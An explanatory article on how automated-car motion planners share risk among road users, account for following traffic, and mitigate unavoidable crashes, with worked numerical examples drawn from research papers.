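The responsibility term gives less weight to people who create the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues identify them by calculating the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic law or the laws of physics. A cyclist, for example, counts as responsible for a possible collision in a place the cyclist could reach physically but not legally. Drivers of motor vehicles always receive a small share of responsibility, because heavy vehicles bring more risk into traffic.

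Discounting the risk to people who break traffic rules can change which manoeuvre the planner chooses. Suppose a pedestrian steps out illegally. Braking hard leaves her with a risk of 0.005 and everyone else with a total of 0.012. Braking gently leaves her with 0.020 and the others with 0.002. Hard braking has the lower overall risk, at 0.017 against 0.022. If the planner counts only half of her risk, the figures become 0.0145 for hard braking and 0.012 for gentle braking, so it brakes gently. With any discount above one-third, the planner accepts more expected injury overall because it gives less weight to the pedestrian's share.

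Supporters of discounting harm to people who break traffic rules argue that those who obey the rules should not have to carry the risks that rule-breakers create. Geisslinger and colleagues also worry that pedestrians will step in front of automated cars on purpose, knowing the cars will stop, and hope that the discount will discourage this. It could do so only if pedestrians knew about it and believed it. Reporting dangerous behaviour to the police would be a more proportionate deterrent than braking less hard.

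Geisslinger acknowledges that people may see the discount as a punishment, but says that this is not its purpose and that it should matter only when the planner has to trade one person's risk against another's. He also cites early research suggesting that cars designed only around responsibility might prioritize avoiding blame over preventing accidents.

Neither expert body clearly endorses giving less weight to injuries of people who break rules. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the European group's support for a "culture of responsibility", but one can encourage responsible behaviour without discounting anyone's injuries. The German commission's ban on distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex does not decide the matter either, because breaking a rule is an action rather than a personal feature.

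In practice, software can observe a violation but rarely the reason for it. Geisslinger and colleagues contrast a careless pedestrian who runs into the road with one who is running for their life. Both would leave the legal area in the same way and receive the same discount, and so would a four-year-old chasing a ball.

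## How can an evasive manoeuvre avoid causing another collision?

Any rule for sharing out risk depends on predicting how a manoeuvre changes other people's risks. To avoid causing another collision, the planner has to account for traffic behind and beside the car and predict how those drivers and riders will respond.

### Braking between an obstacle and a follower

Suppose an automated car and the car behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 15 m apart, when an obstacle appears 45 m ahead of the automated car. The driver behind reacts after 1.2 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², it could stop in 25 m, but the car behind hits it after 2.1 seconds at a closing speed of about 11 m/s. If the automated car brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead, it stops after 44.4 m, just short of the obstacle, and the car behind stops 2.1 m behind it.

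The follower travels 24 m before braking and another 33.3 m while braking, 57.3 m in all. The follower starts 15 m behind the automated car, so the automated car must travel at least 42.3 m before stopping to leave room for it, and at most 45 m to miss the obstacle. If the automated car brakes at a constant rate, that rate must be between 4.44 and 4.72 m/s².

To find this narrow range, the planner needs the distance to the obstacle, the follower's speed and distance, and the grip of the road. It must also estimate how soon the driver behind will react and how hard they will brake, which no sensor can measure in advance. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (Yimer, Wen et al., 2020) uses reaction times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds and maximum braking of 6 to 8 m/s². The table shows the closing speed at impact for drivers at both ends of these ranges, and for one who never brakes.

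| Driver behind | Automated car brakes at 8 m/s² | Automated car brakes at 4.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts after 0.8 s, brakes at 8 m/s² | 4.0 m/s | No collision |
| Reacts after 1.2 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 11.4 m/s | No collision |
| Reacts after 1.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 13.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| Never brakes | 15.5 m/s | 11.6 m/s |

Gentler braking reduces the danger from behind in every row, but it leaves only 60 cm between the car and the obstacle. The car hits the obstacle at 3.6 m/s if the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, or at 4.7 m/s if the obstacle is 42 m away instead of 45 m.

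### Estimating how the follower will brake

Yimer and colleagues concluded from simulations that a two-second gap behind a driverless car is safe only up to 45 km/h if that car makes an emergency stop. This limit is too low, because their formula sets the driverless car's stopping distance at its speed multiplied by 0.02 seconds, which is only 40 cm at 20 m/s. With a two-second gap, the driver in the example could stop in time even if the driverless car braked at 8 m/s².

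Other estimates understate the risk of a collision. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a measure of whether a following car would hit the car in front if that car braked. It predicted contact in 16.5% of simulated cases, assuming that followers brake at 6 m/s². The simulated followers made contact in 30.2% of cases because they braked more gently. The measure was better at ranking situations by danger than at predicting how many would end in a collision.

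*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), which simulates emergency stops by remotely driven vehicles, warns against assuming that every driver behind will brake fully, or at all. A driver may also swerve. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models human drivers, and its simulated followers sometimes combined braking with swerving. At short gaps and high speeds, braking alone could not prevent the collision. A planner that predicts only braking would miss the danger to anyone in the lane the follower swerves into.

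*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains that reaction delays add up along a line of traffic, so the first follower may stop in time while cars further back collide. Suppose a third car is 15 m behind the first follower, and its driver reacts only to the first follower's brake lights, also after 1.2 seconds. If the automated car brakes at 4.5 m/s² and the first follower stops safely, the third car still hits the first follower at a closing speed of 7.2 m/s.

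### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

One way to limit these uncertainties is to define what each driver owes the others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a model at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and it turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

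1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on having right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate the smallest safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it must then brake at b_min or harder. The front car may brake at up to b_max. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

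Assuming the rear driver does not accelerate, the safe distance in the example is 24 + 33.3 − 25 = 32.3 m, but the follower is only 15 m away. Under RSS, a rear driver who is too close must brake, after the response time, until the distance is safe again. The front driver's only duty to the follower is to brake no harder than b_max.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone obeys the model's rules and its assumptions hold. An engineer can therefore check a planner against the rules instead of driving it billions of miles to show that it is safe. But the proof does not cover a driver who is already following too closely. If b_max is 8 m/s², the automated car in the example may brake that hard, and the driver behind is responsible for the collision.

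The model leaves out a duty to protect the follower because that duty could conflict with the car's other constraints. Each nearby vehicle sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so the car can satisfy them all by obeying the strictest one. A duty to the follower would add a lower limit, which could exceed the strictest upper limit. If the follower in the example were 12 m behind instead of 15 m, the car would have to travel at least 45.3 m before stopping for the follower to avoid hitting it, but the obstacle is only 45 m away. Resolving such conflicts means considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and needs a different proof.

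The fifth rule might seem to require gentler braking, since the automated car could then avoid both collisions. Formally, when another driver breaks the rules, the car must make an evasive manoeuvre if a legal one exists. The manoeuvre must avoid that driver and end in a safe situation. It must also respect the car's duties to all other road users, so that the car doesn't cause a new crash, for example by swerving into a car alongside.

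However, RSS tests the manoeuvre with a "naive prediction", in which the other driver's acceleration stays the same. Under this prediction, a follower who has not yet started to brake would continue at 20 m/s and hit the automated car whether it braked at 8 or 4.5 m/s², so neither counts as a successful evasive manoeuvre. Unless the car can move aside, the fifth rule does not require it to choose the gentler braking, which would in fact have prevented the crash.

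### Avoiding blame without avoiding the crash

Planners scored by fault can have the same weakness. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) adds a rule-based emergency brake to a learned driving system for a simulation contest. The contest gave a car zero for a scene if it caused a collision, but a car hit from behind only stopped earning points for progress.

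Across two runs of 150 scenes, the brake cut the average number of scenes with at-fault collisions from 34 to 11. In the first run, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that such abrupt braking would be a hazard on the road. The brake may still have reduced harm overall, since the number of scenes with at-fault collisions fell by 23 in that run, but the results do not include collision severity.

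The brake relies only on a front camera. It calculates the deceleration needed to stop 2.5 m short of the obstacle, allowing for 0.4 seconds of delay, then adds 20%. In the example, this gives about 7 m/s². If the car kept braking at that rate, the following vehicle would hit it at about 9 m/s.

A planner can also learn to brake in ways that endanger traffic behind it. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained existing planners on simulated encounters with hidden hazards, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a parked vehicle. The training made the planners much better at avoiding these hazards, but also more likely to slow down or stop when nothing was hidden. Ma and colleagues then tested the planners in 148 encounters from recorded traffic, most of which involved someone approaching from behind.

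The planner PlanT collided in 34.2% of these encounters after the training, compared with 2.5% for a version trained only on ordinary driving. Counting only collisions that were PlanT's fault lowers the 34.2% to 2.5%, which hides nearly all of the increase.

But the 34.2% is also misleading, because the recorded followers never react to the planner's car. When Ma and colleagues let them brake at up to 3.4 m/s², the collision rate was 2.5% if they perceived the car's movements with a delay of 0.1 seconds and 11.3% if the delay was one second. The extra braking was therefore dangerous mainly when the driver behind was distracted.

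### Fixed and responsive predictions

Under a fixed prediction, each road user behaves the same way whatever the automated car does. This works reasonably well for a car far ahead, but poorly for a following car, which will usually brake when the automated car does. In the example, if the following car were predicted to hold its speed, every stop would appear to end in a rear-end collision, and the planner could not find the solution at 4.5 m/s².

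With a responsive prediction, the planner calculates the follower's movement separately for each candidate trajectory. It estimates when the following driver would notice the braking, how hard they would brake, and whether the two cars would collide. This takes more computation, and the result depends on the driver model. A cautious planner could test each candidate against several kinds of driver, including one who never brakes, and weight the results by how likely each kind is.

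*Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (2020) describes a planner that uses responsive predictions in model predictive control. In 1,000 simulated trials, the automated car had seven frontal or side collisions and 20 rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions may have been more common because the simulated drivers directly behind the car assumed that it would hold its speed.

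Other systems respond directly to danger from behind. The emergency braking controller in *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021) accounts for the risk of a rear collision as well as the danger ahead. *REACT* (2025) describes a collision-warning system that signals the automated car to speed up when a vehicle behind accelerates unexpectedly. Speeding up avoided a collision in the published example, but it works only if the road ahead is clear.

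### Steering into other traffic

Swerving can avoid an obstacle that is too close to brake for, but it brings the car nearer to people in the next lane. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) extends RSS to emergency lane changes beside a platoon, a line of vehicles travelling close together. Its planner combines the RSS safe distances with a penalty that grows as the car approaches other vehicles, and it moves the car between lanes along a smooth S-shaped path.

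Before moving in front of the platoon, the car has to confirm that it will be a safe distance ahead of the leading vehicle halfway through the lane change, even if that vehicle accelerates as hard as it can. If there is not enough room, the car brakes and waits to move in behind the last vehicle. If the vehicles can communicate, the car can signal them to open a gap by slowing down or speeding up.

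Lin and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a vehicle 100 m ahead makes an emergency stop. The automated car and the platoon start at 22.22 m/s, with the platoon about 30 m behind in the next lane.

- A conventional planner swerves at constant speed. The platoon has to slow from 22.22 to 8.31 m/s in three seconds, and it also moves sideways.
- The extended planner without communication slows to 4.92 m/s before completing its lane change.
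- With communication, the car slows only to 16.59 m/s before changing lane. The platoon's leader brakes earlier and more gently.

The extended planner protects the platoon, but the scenario has no vehicle directly behind the automated car. If there were one, slowing to 4.92 m/s on a motorway would be dangerous. Lin and colleagues also assume that messages arrive within about half a millisecond and are never lost.

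*Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited form of swerving on a real vehicle, which had to stay in its lane to comply with steering regulations. The car drove at about 50 km/h towards a pedestrian dummy that emerged from behind an obstruction. Its software sampled many steering trajectories and calculated the risk of each, using random samples of where the pedestrian might go. It then chose the least risky option among steering, braking and carrying on.

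When the dummy appeared too late for braking to work, the car avoided it by steering in 88.2% of runs. In an easier test where braking was the right choice, the car avoided the dummy in 64.7% of runs. The dummy became visible at different times in the two tests, so they do not show that steering works better in general. When Tolksdorf and colleagues tested each manoeuvre separately, braking succeeded more often if the car could see the dummy early.

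Staying in lane protects most traffic alongside, but a 2 m wide car in a 4 m lane can still move a metre sideways. That is enough to hit a motorcyclist riding between lanes, as one rider was in the two April 2024 crashes that led to Zoox's recall. The software's risk calculation includes only the pedestrian, so it would leave out both the motorcyclist and a driver following behind when the car brakes for a false alarm. The car reacted unnecessarily in half the runs in which the dummy passed close in front without being on a collision course.

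Including one more road user looks feasible. Each steering trajectory took about 1.1 milliseconds to generate and assess, including 0.9 for the risk calculation. Repeating that calculation for one follower would raise the total to about 2 milliseconds, which still allows nearly 100 trajectories in the 200 milliseconds between plans.

### Crashes without contact

A manoeuvre can also injure people whom the car never touches. The platoon that slowed by 13.91 m/s in three seconds braked at an average of 4.6 m/s². Lin and colleagues report no collision in that run, so its harm would be zero under an objective based only on collisions. But if one of those vehicles had been a bus, its standing passengers could easily have fallen, since every standing volunteer in the tests by Krašna and colleagues had to take a step at only 2.5 m/s².

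Cyclists are at particular risk because hard braking or a sudden turn can make them fall. Suppose an automated car swerves into a cycle lane and stops 12 m in front of a cyclist travelling at 7 m/s. The cyclist takes a second to react and then has 5 m left, so they must brake at 4.9 m/s² to avoid the car. If they can brake at only 4 m/s² without losing control, they may fall before reaching the car or steer into traffic.

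A responsive prediction can hide this danger. If the planner assumes that the cyclist will brake as hard as necessary, it predicts no contact and treats the swerve as safe. With a fixed prediction that the cyclist will continue at 7 m/s, the planner would at least detect a collision.

RSS forbids cutting in closer than the safe distance, but that distance depends on the braking rate assumed for the cyclist. At 4 m/s², it is 13.1 m and the swerve breaks the rule. At 6 m/s², which might be reasonable for a car, it is 11.1 m and the swerve is allowed.

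The planner could calculate how hard each manoeuvre would force other people to brake or steer, and penalise any that could make them fall or lose control. If the car stopped 18 m ahead of the cyclist instead of 12 m, the cyclist would need to brake at only 2.2 m/s². The limits on braking and steering would have to differ for cyclists, motorcyclists and buses.

However, penalising every effect on others would be a mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car would block traffic if it changed lanes only when nobody had to adjust.

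### A pedestrian ahead and a driver behind

The strongest objection to considering the following driver is that it could endanger someone in front. If the obstacle in the first example is a pedestrian, braking at 4.5 m/s² protects the driver behind but stops the car only 60 cm from the pedestrian. Unlike that driver, the pedestrian has no car body for protection and did not choose to follow too closely.

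Minimising total injury does not fully answer this objection. On the car injury curves that Li and Okhrin list, a rear-end collision at 11.4 m/s between two equally heavy cars, each carrying one person, causes about 0.05 expected serious injuries. On the pedestrian curve in *HABIT*, hitting the pedestrian at 4.7 m/s has a 14% chance of causing serious injury. A planner that minimised the total would therefore accept up to a 36% chance of hitting the pedestrian at that speed to prevent the rear-end collision, a trade many people would reject.

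*Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues, 2024) ranks possible outcomes by severity, with death or serious injury above minor injury and property damage. Because an evasive manoeuvre may lead to another accident, it recommends aggressive ones only when ordinary ones would fail to prevent a severe loss. The ranking puts a pedestrian's life above damage to a car, but it gives less guidance when swerving to save the pedestrian could kill a motorcyclist behind the vehicle.

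A planner can prioritise the pedestrian and still account for the vehicle behind. It could set a minimum distance from the pedestrian and brake only as hard as needed to keep it. The table shows how this distance affects the rear-end collision if the driver behind reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

| Distance left to the pedestrian | Braking rate | Closing speed of follower at impact |
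|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 4.5 m/s² | No collision |
| 3 m | 4.8 m/s² | 2.0 m/s |
| 5 m | 5.0 m/s² | 3.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 5.7 m/s² | 6.4 m/s |
| 20 m | 8.0 m/s² | 11.4 m/s |

Leaving 5 m gives the pedestrian much better protection against errors and still cuts the follower's closing speed by two-thirds compared with full braking. The car can also brake harder if its rear sensors show that the driver behind has started to brake early.

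The planner can often avoid the conflict by leaving more room in advance. To stop without the follower hitting it, the car needs a clear distance ahead equal to the follower's stopping distance minus the gap between them. At 20 m/s with a follower 15 m behind, that is 42 m, and at 15 m/s it is 22 m with the same gap. Lin and colleagues cite a driving strategy that keeps extra space in front so that moderate braking is enough if a human driver makes a mistake. The extra space slows traffic, and in a busy lane other drivers may move into it.

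## What should the planner do when a crash is unavoidable or has already begun?

Even a planner that leaves plenty of room can face an unavoidable crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a lorry skids in from the next lane and stops 10 m ahead. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² for braking and steering combined, the car needs 14 m to stop. Swerving, even with some braking to gain time, moves it at most 1.9 m sideways, but it needs 2.15 m to clear the lorry. The car will hit the lorry whatever the planner does, but the planner can still affect the impact speed. Full braking in a straight line reduces it to 8.1 m/s, while with the widest swerve the car hits the lorry's corner at about 13 m/s.

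### Recognising that a collision is unavoidable

When a car can no longer avoid a crash, roboticists say it is in an inevitable collision state, a term from a 2004 paper by Fraichard and Asama. This is hard to prove in traffic because the proof would have to cover every possible manoeuvre and everyone else's future movements. A sampling planner tests only some trajectories, so it may find no collision-free trajectory even when one exists.

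Practical systems therefore switch to crash mitigation when a measure of danger passes a threshold. Tariq, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *RCMS*, combine two measures. One is how close the vehicles are, allowing for their size and orientation. The other is the time until they are closest:

t = −(p · v) / |v|²

Here p is the other vehicle's position relative to the ego vehicle, and v is its relative velocity. Suppose a car in the next lane is 10 m ahead and 3.5 m to the left. The ego vehicle is closing on it at 8 m/s, and the other car is drifting right at 2 m/s. The formula gives 1.3 seconds, when their centres would be less than 1 m apart, so they would collide. A measure based only on distance along the lane could miss this danger.

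Each measure detects dangers that the other misses or detects too late. If two cars are nearly touching at the same speed, the predicted time to collision is infinite, but the proximity measure detects the danger. If the car in front is further away and brakes, the proximity measure reacts too late, and the time measure gives more warning.

The system switches on when either measure passes a high threshold, and off only when both have fallen below lower ones. The gap between the thresholds stops the car from switching back and forth between two planners with different aims. Tariq and colleagues criticise an earlier design that switched off after a fixed time, because it could hand back control before the emergency was over.

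It makes sense to keep the two aims apart because a planner that treats collisions as acceptable may choose one for convenience. *A Framework for Collision-Tolerant Optimal Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mote, Afman and Feron, 2016) simulated a vehicle that had to stop just short of a wall. When collisions were allowed, the planner chose to hit the wall, and the vehicle finished 12% sooner.

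### How likely must the crash be?

Switching to mitigation before a crash is certain can reduce its severity, but it also makes the crash more likely. Parseh (2022), in *Pre-crash motion planning for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable collision scenarios*, a thesis from KTH in Stockholm, therefore proposes an adjustable threshold for the probability of a collision. Mitigation has the lower risk when

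p > S_mitigate / S_avoid

where p is the chance that the attempt to avoid the crash fails, S_avoid is the severity if it does, and S_mitigate is the severity of the crash that the planner would otherwise accept.

Suppose the car's sensors cannot locate the edge of the lorry precisely, so a swerve might narrowly miss it or hit it. Li and Okhrin's frontal curve gives a 4.6% chance of serious injury for straight braking and 10.5% for a failed swerve, assuming the lorry brings the car to a complete stop in both cases. Braking then carries the lower risk of serious injury if the swerve has more than a 44% chance of failing. Parseh found statistically significant differences in collision severity between different ways of using the threshold.

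### Planners that choose the least harmful crash

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) designed a model predictive controller that accounts for unavoidable crashes. It normally balances following the intended path, avoiding obstacles, obeying road rules and keeping the vehicle stable. When it cannot avoid a collision, its objective also includes the crash's potential severity, which depends on the angle, the relative speed and the ratio of the vehicles' masses. In simulation, it avoided obstacles where possible and otherwise made the crash less severe. Tariq and colleagues object that the method does not specify when to activate mitigation, and that its simplified vehicle model could produce commands the car cannot follow.

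Amir Khajepour, one of the researchers, told Inside Unmanned Systems that the system might hit a passenger vehicle rather than a large lorry. Under the injury formulas given earlier, whether that reduces total harm depends partly on how many people are in the other vehicle. If a 1,500 kg automated car hits the back of a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s, its passenger has a 4.2% chance of serious injury if the other vehicle is an equally heavy car, and 11.5% if it is a 15-tonne lorry. With one person in the other vehicle, the expected number of serious injuries across both vehicles is 0.070 for hitting the car and 0.124 for hitting the lorry, so hitting the car still looks better. But if the other car holds four people, whom the software may be unable to count, its total rises to 0.152 and hitting the lorry is better.

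In *Employing Severity of Injury to Contextualize Complex Risk Mitigation Scenarios*, Serafim Guardini, Spalanzani and colleagues (2020) criticise earlier systems for considering only the automated car's occupants. They divide the surroundings into a grid and multiply the probability that something occupies each cell by the severity of the injury that hitting it would cause. Pedestrians and vehicles have separate injury curves, and designers can weight each group.

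They estimate the impact speed as the relative speed minus the braking rate multiplied by the time to collision. If that time assumes constant speed, as such estimates usually do, the result is too high. For a pedestrian 10 m ahead of a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s, the formula gives an impact speed of 9.7 m/s, when the correct value is 8.1 m/s. On the *HABIT* curve, this error raises the pedestrian's estimated chance of serious injury from 30% to 41%.

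Serafim Guardini, Spalanzani and colleagues (2022) then built a planner around such a map in *Minimal Injury Risk Motion Planning using Active Mitigation and Sampling Model Predictive Control*. It samples many sequences of controls and, if a collision is inevitable, selects the target with the lowest total injury risk to all road users. They tested it on a real vehicle by merging simulated obstacles into the sensor data, so it could plan for a crash without hitting anyone. The planner ran in real time and found collision-free trajectories in complex scenes, or workable targets when no such trajectory existed. The test shows that a car can run such software, but injuries were only estimated, using the same model that the planner relied on to minimise them.

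Other designs have also been tested only in simulation. *Integrated Crash Avoidance and Mitigation Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) combines path following, avoidance and mitigation in one controller, with a severity term based on crash statistics. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* describes software that learned to steer and brake during an accident. One version of the reward counted the people involved, and another estimated injury. In some cases the software reduced total injury severity by 60% compared with emergency braking in a straight line.

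Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden plans a project on the same problem, *VITA*, for 2027 and 2028. Researchers from vehicle safety and electrical engineering are to develop a model predictive controller that minimises injuries. According to the project description, existing frameworks cannot distinguish between the consequences of different collisions, but this claim overlooks the work by Wang, Serafim Guardini and Parseh.

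### Choosing the point of impact

Sometimes the planner can reduce injuries by changing which part of the car takes the impact. Parseh, Asplund and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method Towards Minimizing Collision Severity for Highly Automated Vehicles*, used records of real accidents to relate the point of impact to injury severity. They computed in advance a library of trajectories that the vehicle can physically drive. In an emergency, the software scores them and picks the one with the lowest predicted severity for vehicle occupants. In simulation, the chosen trajectory reduced the severity for people in the passenger vehicles involved.

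A library of precomputed trajectories suits the short time available. Parseh said in KTH's *Agreeing on how to collide* (2021) that a vehicle usually has one or two seconds to choose and carry out a manoeuvre. But a trajectory computed for dry asphalt may be impossible to follow on ice.

The timing also has to be accurate. Suppose a car is crossing a junction at 10 m/s, and in one second another car will hit the door beside its passenger. Accelerating at 3 m/s² would move the car 1.5 m further forward by then, so the other car would hit behind the passenger. If the other car arrived 0.15 seconds earlier than predicted, it would still hit the door.

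*Emergency Collision Avoidance and Mitigation Using Model Predictive Control and Artificial Potential Function* (Shang and Eskandarian, 2022) describes a planner that protects a chosen part of the car with an objective borrowed from electrostatics. The planner treats the edges of vehicles and roads as lines of electric charge that repel each other, and places an extra charge at the driver's seat. Minimising the total energy keeps that seat furthest from danger. Across 192 simulated cases in eight scenarios, the extra charge reduced collisions at the protected part by 43%.

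That figure measures where the impacts fell, not how many people they would have injured. The objective depends on positions and shapes but not on impact speed, so a planner using it could choose a faster crash on the empty side of the car. In a robotaxi, the extra penalty would have to depend on where the passenger sits. Turning the empty side towards the impact may also move the impact closer to someone in the other vehicle.

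### Spin, drift and the second collision

Taking the first impact where it does the least harm may raise the risk of a second one. A hit behind the rear wheels spares the passenger compartment but tends to spin the car, which may then slide into another lane. *Post Impact Vehicle Path Control in Multiple Event Accidents* reports that about 25% of accidents involving passenger vehicles include more than one harmful event. According to *Robust post impact vehicle motion control using torque vectoring* (2019), several statistical studies suggest that the risk of injury is significantly higher in these accidents than in single crashes.

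A final report published by Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, identifies losing kinetic energy and limiting sideways drift as two priorities after an impact. Suppose a collision leaves a car travelling at 20 m/s, 10° away from the direction of its lane. Without braking or steering, it would continue across the road. If it brakes at 8 m/s² without correcting its course, it stops after 25 m, having drifted 4.3 m sideways, more than the width of a typical lane. If it left the collision at 10 m/s instead, the same braking would limit the drift to 1.1 m.

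One existing approach uses the airbag system's crash signal to trigger automatic braking. *Post-Impact Motion Planning and Tracking Control for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a planner that finds a new path around other obstacles after the first collision, while a controller stabilises the car. This requires the sensors, steering and brakes to still work. The planner also has to re-estimate the car's motion, because its earlier plan assumed there would be no impact.

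In Parseh's thesis, the planner accounts for this danger when it chooses the first collision, because the cost function includes the risks of the car's motion after impact. For example, suppose one trajectory has a 4% chance of serious injury in the first impact and leaves the car in its lane. Another has a 3% chance but spins the car into oncoming traffic, with a 20% chance of a second collision that would cause serious injury 30% of the time. The second collision adds about 6 percentage points, which brings the second trajectory's total risk to about 9%, more than twice that of the first. Designers can adjust the cost function to the setting, since drifting across an empty verge is less dangerous than drifting across a motorway.

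### Evasive manoeuvres at a T-junction

Arab and colleagues examine an evasive minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car may swerve sharply or go into a controlled skid. In their 1,880 simulations of a T-junction where a truck blocks the road, steering avoided 81% of the collisions, with a mean impact speed of 9.0 km/h. Emergency braking alone avoided 45%, with a mean impact speed of 18.9 km/h.

These figures come from the 1,165 main simulations, all on a dry road, with the car travelling at 30 to 72 km/h and the truck at 10 km/h. The remaining runs tested a coarser grid and different levels of grip. With one second of warning and less than about a third of dry-road grip, the car could not avoid the truck at any speed.

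The mean impact speeds must count each avoided collision as zero, because some are as low as 9.0 km/h, and even a car at 54 km/h that brakes at 1 g from 0.4 seconds before the predicted impact hits at about 37 km/h. On that basis, the collisions that remained averaged about 47 km/h with steering and 34 km/h with braking alone. The average is higher with steering because only the hardest cases remained, and perhaps also because a failed swerve loses less speed than braking does, as in the lorry example.

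The car failed to avoid the truck but still had a way to make the crash milder in only 22 of the 1,165 simulations (1.9%). The junction made stopping and steering round the truck almost equally difficult, so the car usually either avoided the truck or hit it hard.

Arab and colleagues estimate severity from the relative speed of the car and the obstacle. This leaves out the point of impact, any spin or second collision, and injuries to passengers from the swerve. They list a rear-end crash after an unnecessary manoeuvre and a collision with oncoming traffic after a late one among the hazards, but their simulations do not vary either. The 81% figure is therefore evidence that steering avoids the truck, but not that it reduces total injuries.

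Their model of the system's behaviour ends with a post-incident state in which the car turns on its hazard lights and alerts the emergency services. The model does not include a decision about whether the car should then move.

### Stay, move aside or hold the brakes

Braking usually reduces the danger of a second impact while a car is still moving after the first. Once the car has stopped, the planner has to decide whether to stay or pull over. If the car stays in a traffic lane, another driver may hit it, but if it moves, it may run over or drag someone it has already hit, as the Cruise robotaxi did.

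To choose between them, the software needs to know:

- what the car hit, and whether anyone it was tracking before the impact has disappeared from view
- whether anyone is under the car, against it or in the path it would take
- whether its tyres, steering and brakes still work
- where it is on the road, how fast traffic is approaching, and whether those drivers can see it

The table compares moving the car with staying put in four invented cases, using expected serious injuries per 1,000 such events. In the first case, there is a 10% chance that the cyclist is under the car, and moving would then cause serious injury 80% of the time, so the expected number for moving is 80. Staying carries a 1% chance that another vehicle hits the car, and 10% of those collisions cause a serious injury, so the expected number for staying is 1.

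| What has happened | Move aside | Stay | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street, hit a cyclist who is now out of view | 80 | 1 | Stay |
| City street, scraped a bollard, nobody nearby | 0.1 | 1 | Move |
| Motorway at night, hit a barrier | 0.8 | 30 | Move |
| Motorway at night, hit a pedestrian who is now out of view | 80 | 30 | Stay |

Whether the car should move depends mainly on the estimated probability that someone is trapped under it. On the city street, moving is safer only if that probability is below about 1 in 800. If the sensors don't cover the area under the car, failing to detect anyone there is weak evidence that nobody is trapped. The planner should give much more weight to having detected a person in front of the car just before the impact. On the motorway, staying is dangerous enough that the car should also warn approaching traffic and call for help immediately.

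If the car stays, it should normally hold its brakes. Suppose an equally heavy car runs into it from behind at 10 m/s, and the two move off together at 5 m/s. If the stationary car's brakes slow them at 3 m/s², they stop within about 4 m. If both cars rolled freely, slowing at 0.2 m/s², they could travel about 60 m, possibly into people helping at the scene. Holding the brakes does not help someone already pinned under a wheel, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes or lift the car.

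### Objections to planning for a crash

Many people would find it unacceptable for software to choose whom to hit, but much of crash mitigation involves no such choice. The car can brake, protect its occupied seats or avoid spinning into traffic without selecting a victim. Any response, including braking in a straight line, affects who gets hurt, but that does not remove the moral difference between failing to miss someone and steering into someone who was safe. Designers could also forbid the car to steer towards anyone who was not already in danger, and accept that it would sometimes have a worse crash as a result.

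Researchers have mostly left the remaining choices to others. Serafim Guardini and colleagues leave the final weights to manufacturers and government policy. The University of Waterloo's *System can minimize damage when self-driving vehicles crash* says that Wang and colleagues did not decide whether a car should put its own occupants first. Khajepour wants common rules for all manufacturers. But the software cannot run without some ranking. The Engineer reports that the first rule of the Waterloo system is to avoid pedestrians.

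A second objection is that the software may wrongly conclude that a crash is inevitable and then cause one. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge this danger. In the lorry example, suppose the planner estimates that the swerve has a 60% chance of failing, so it brakes and accepts a 4.6% risk of serious injury. If the true chance was 20%, swerving would have had a risk of only 2.1%. If the planner instead estimates 20% when the true chance is 60%, it swerves and accepts a 6.3% risk when braking would have had a risk of 4.6%.

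Designers can raise the threshold when predictions are unreliable, and have the planner keep looking for a way to avoid the crash after mitigation begins. The system built by Tariq and colleagues keeps replanning with an objective that still rewards distance from other vehicles. In a simulated motorway test, a car swerved in front of the ego vehicle while another followed closely. Emergency braking led to a rear-end collision and holding course led to a collision with the swerving car, but their system slowed slightly and steered onto the shoulder without hitting either. All three published scenarios ended without a crash, so they are better evidence that the system keeps trying to avoid collisions than that it makes them less severe.

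Critics can also argue that unavoidable crashes are too rare to justify the extra software. Khajepour replies that automated cars will still meet black ice and falling boulders. That is a reason to expect some crashes to remain, but it doesn't show whether a complex planner would make them much less harmful. The T-junction study partly supports the critics, since a milder crash was an option in so few of its simulations. Complexity also brings its own risks. Parseh warns that even minor differences between manufacturers' algorithms could make cars behave differently in the same emergency.

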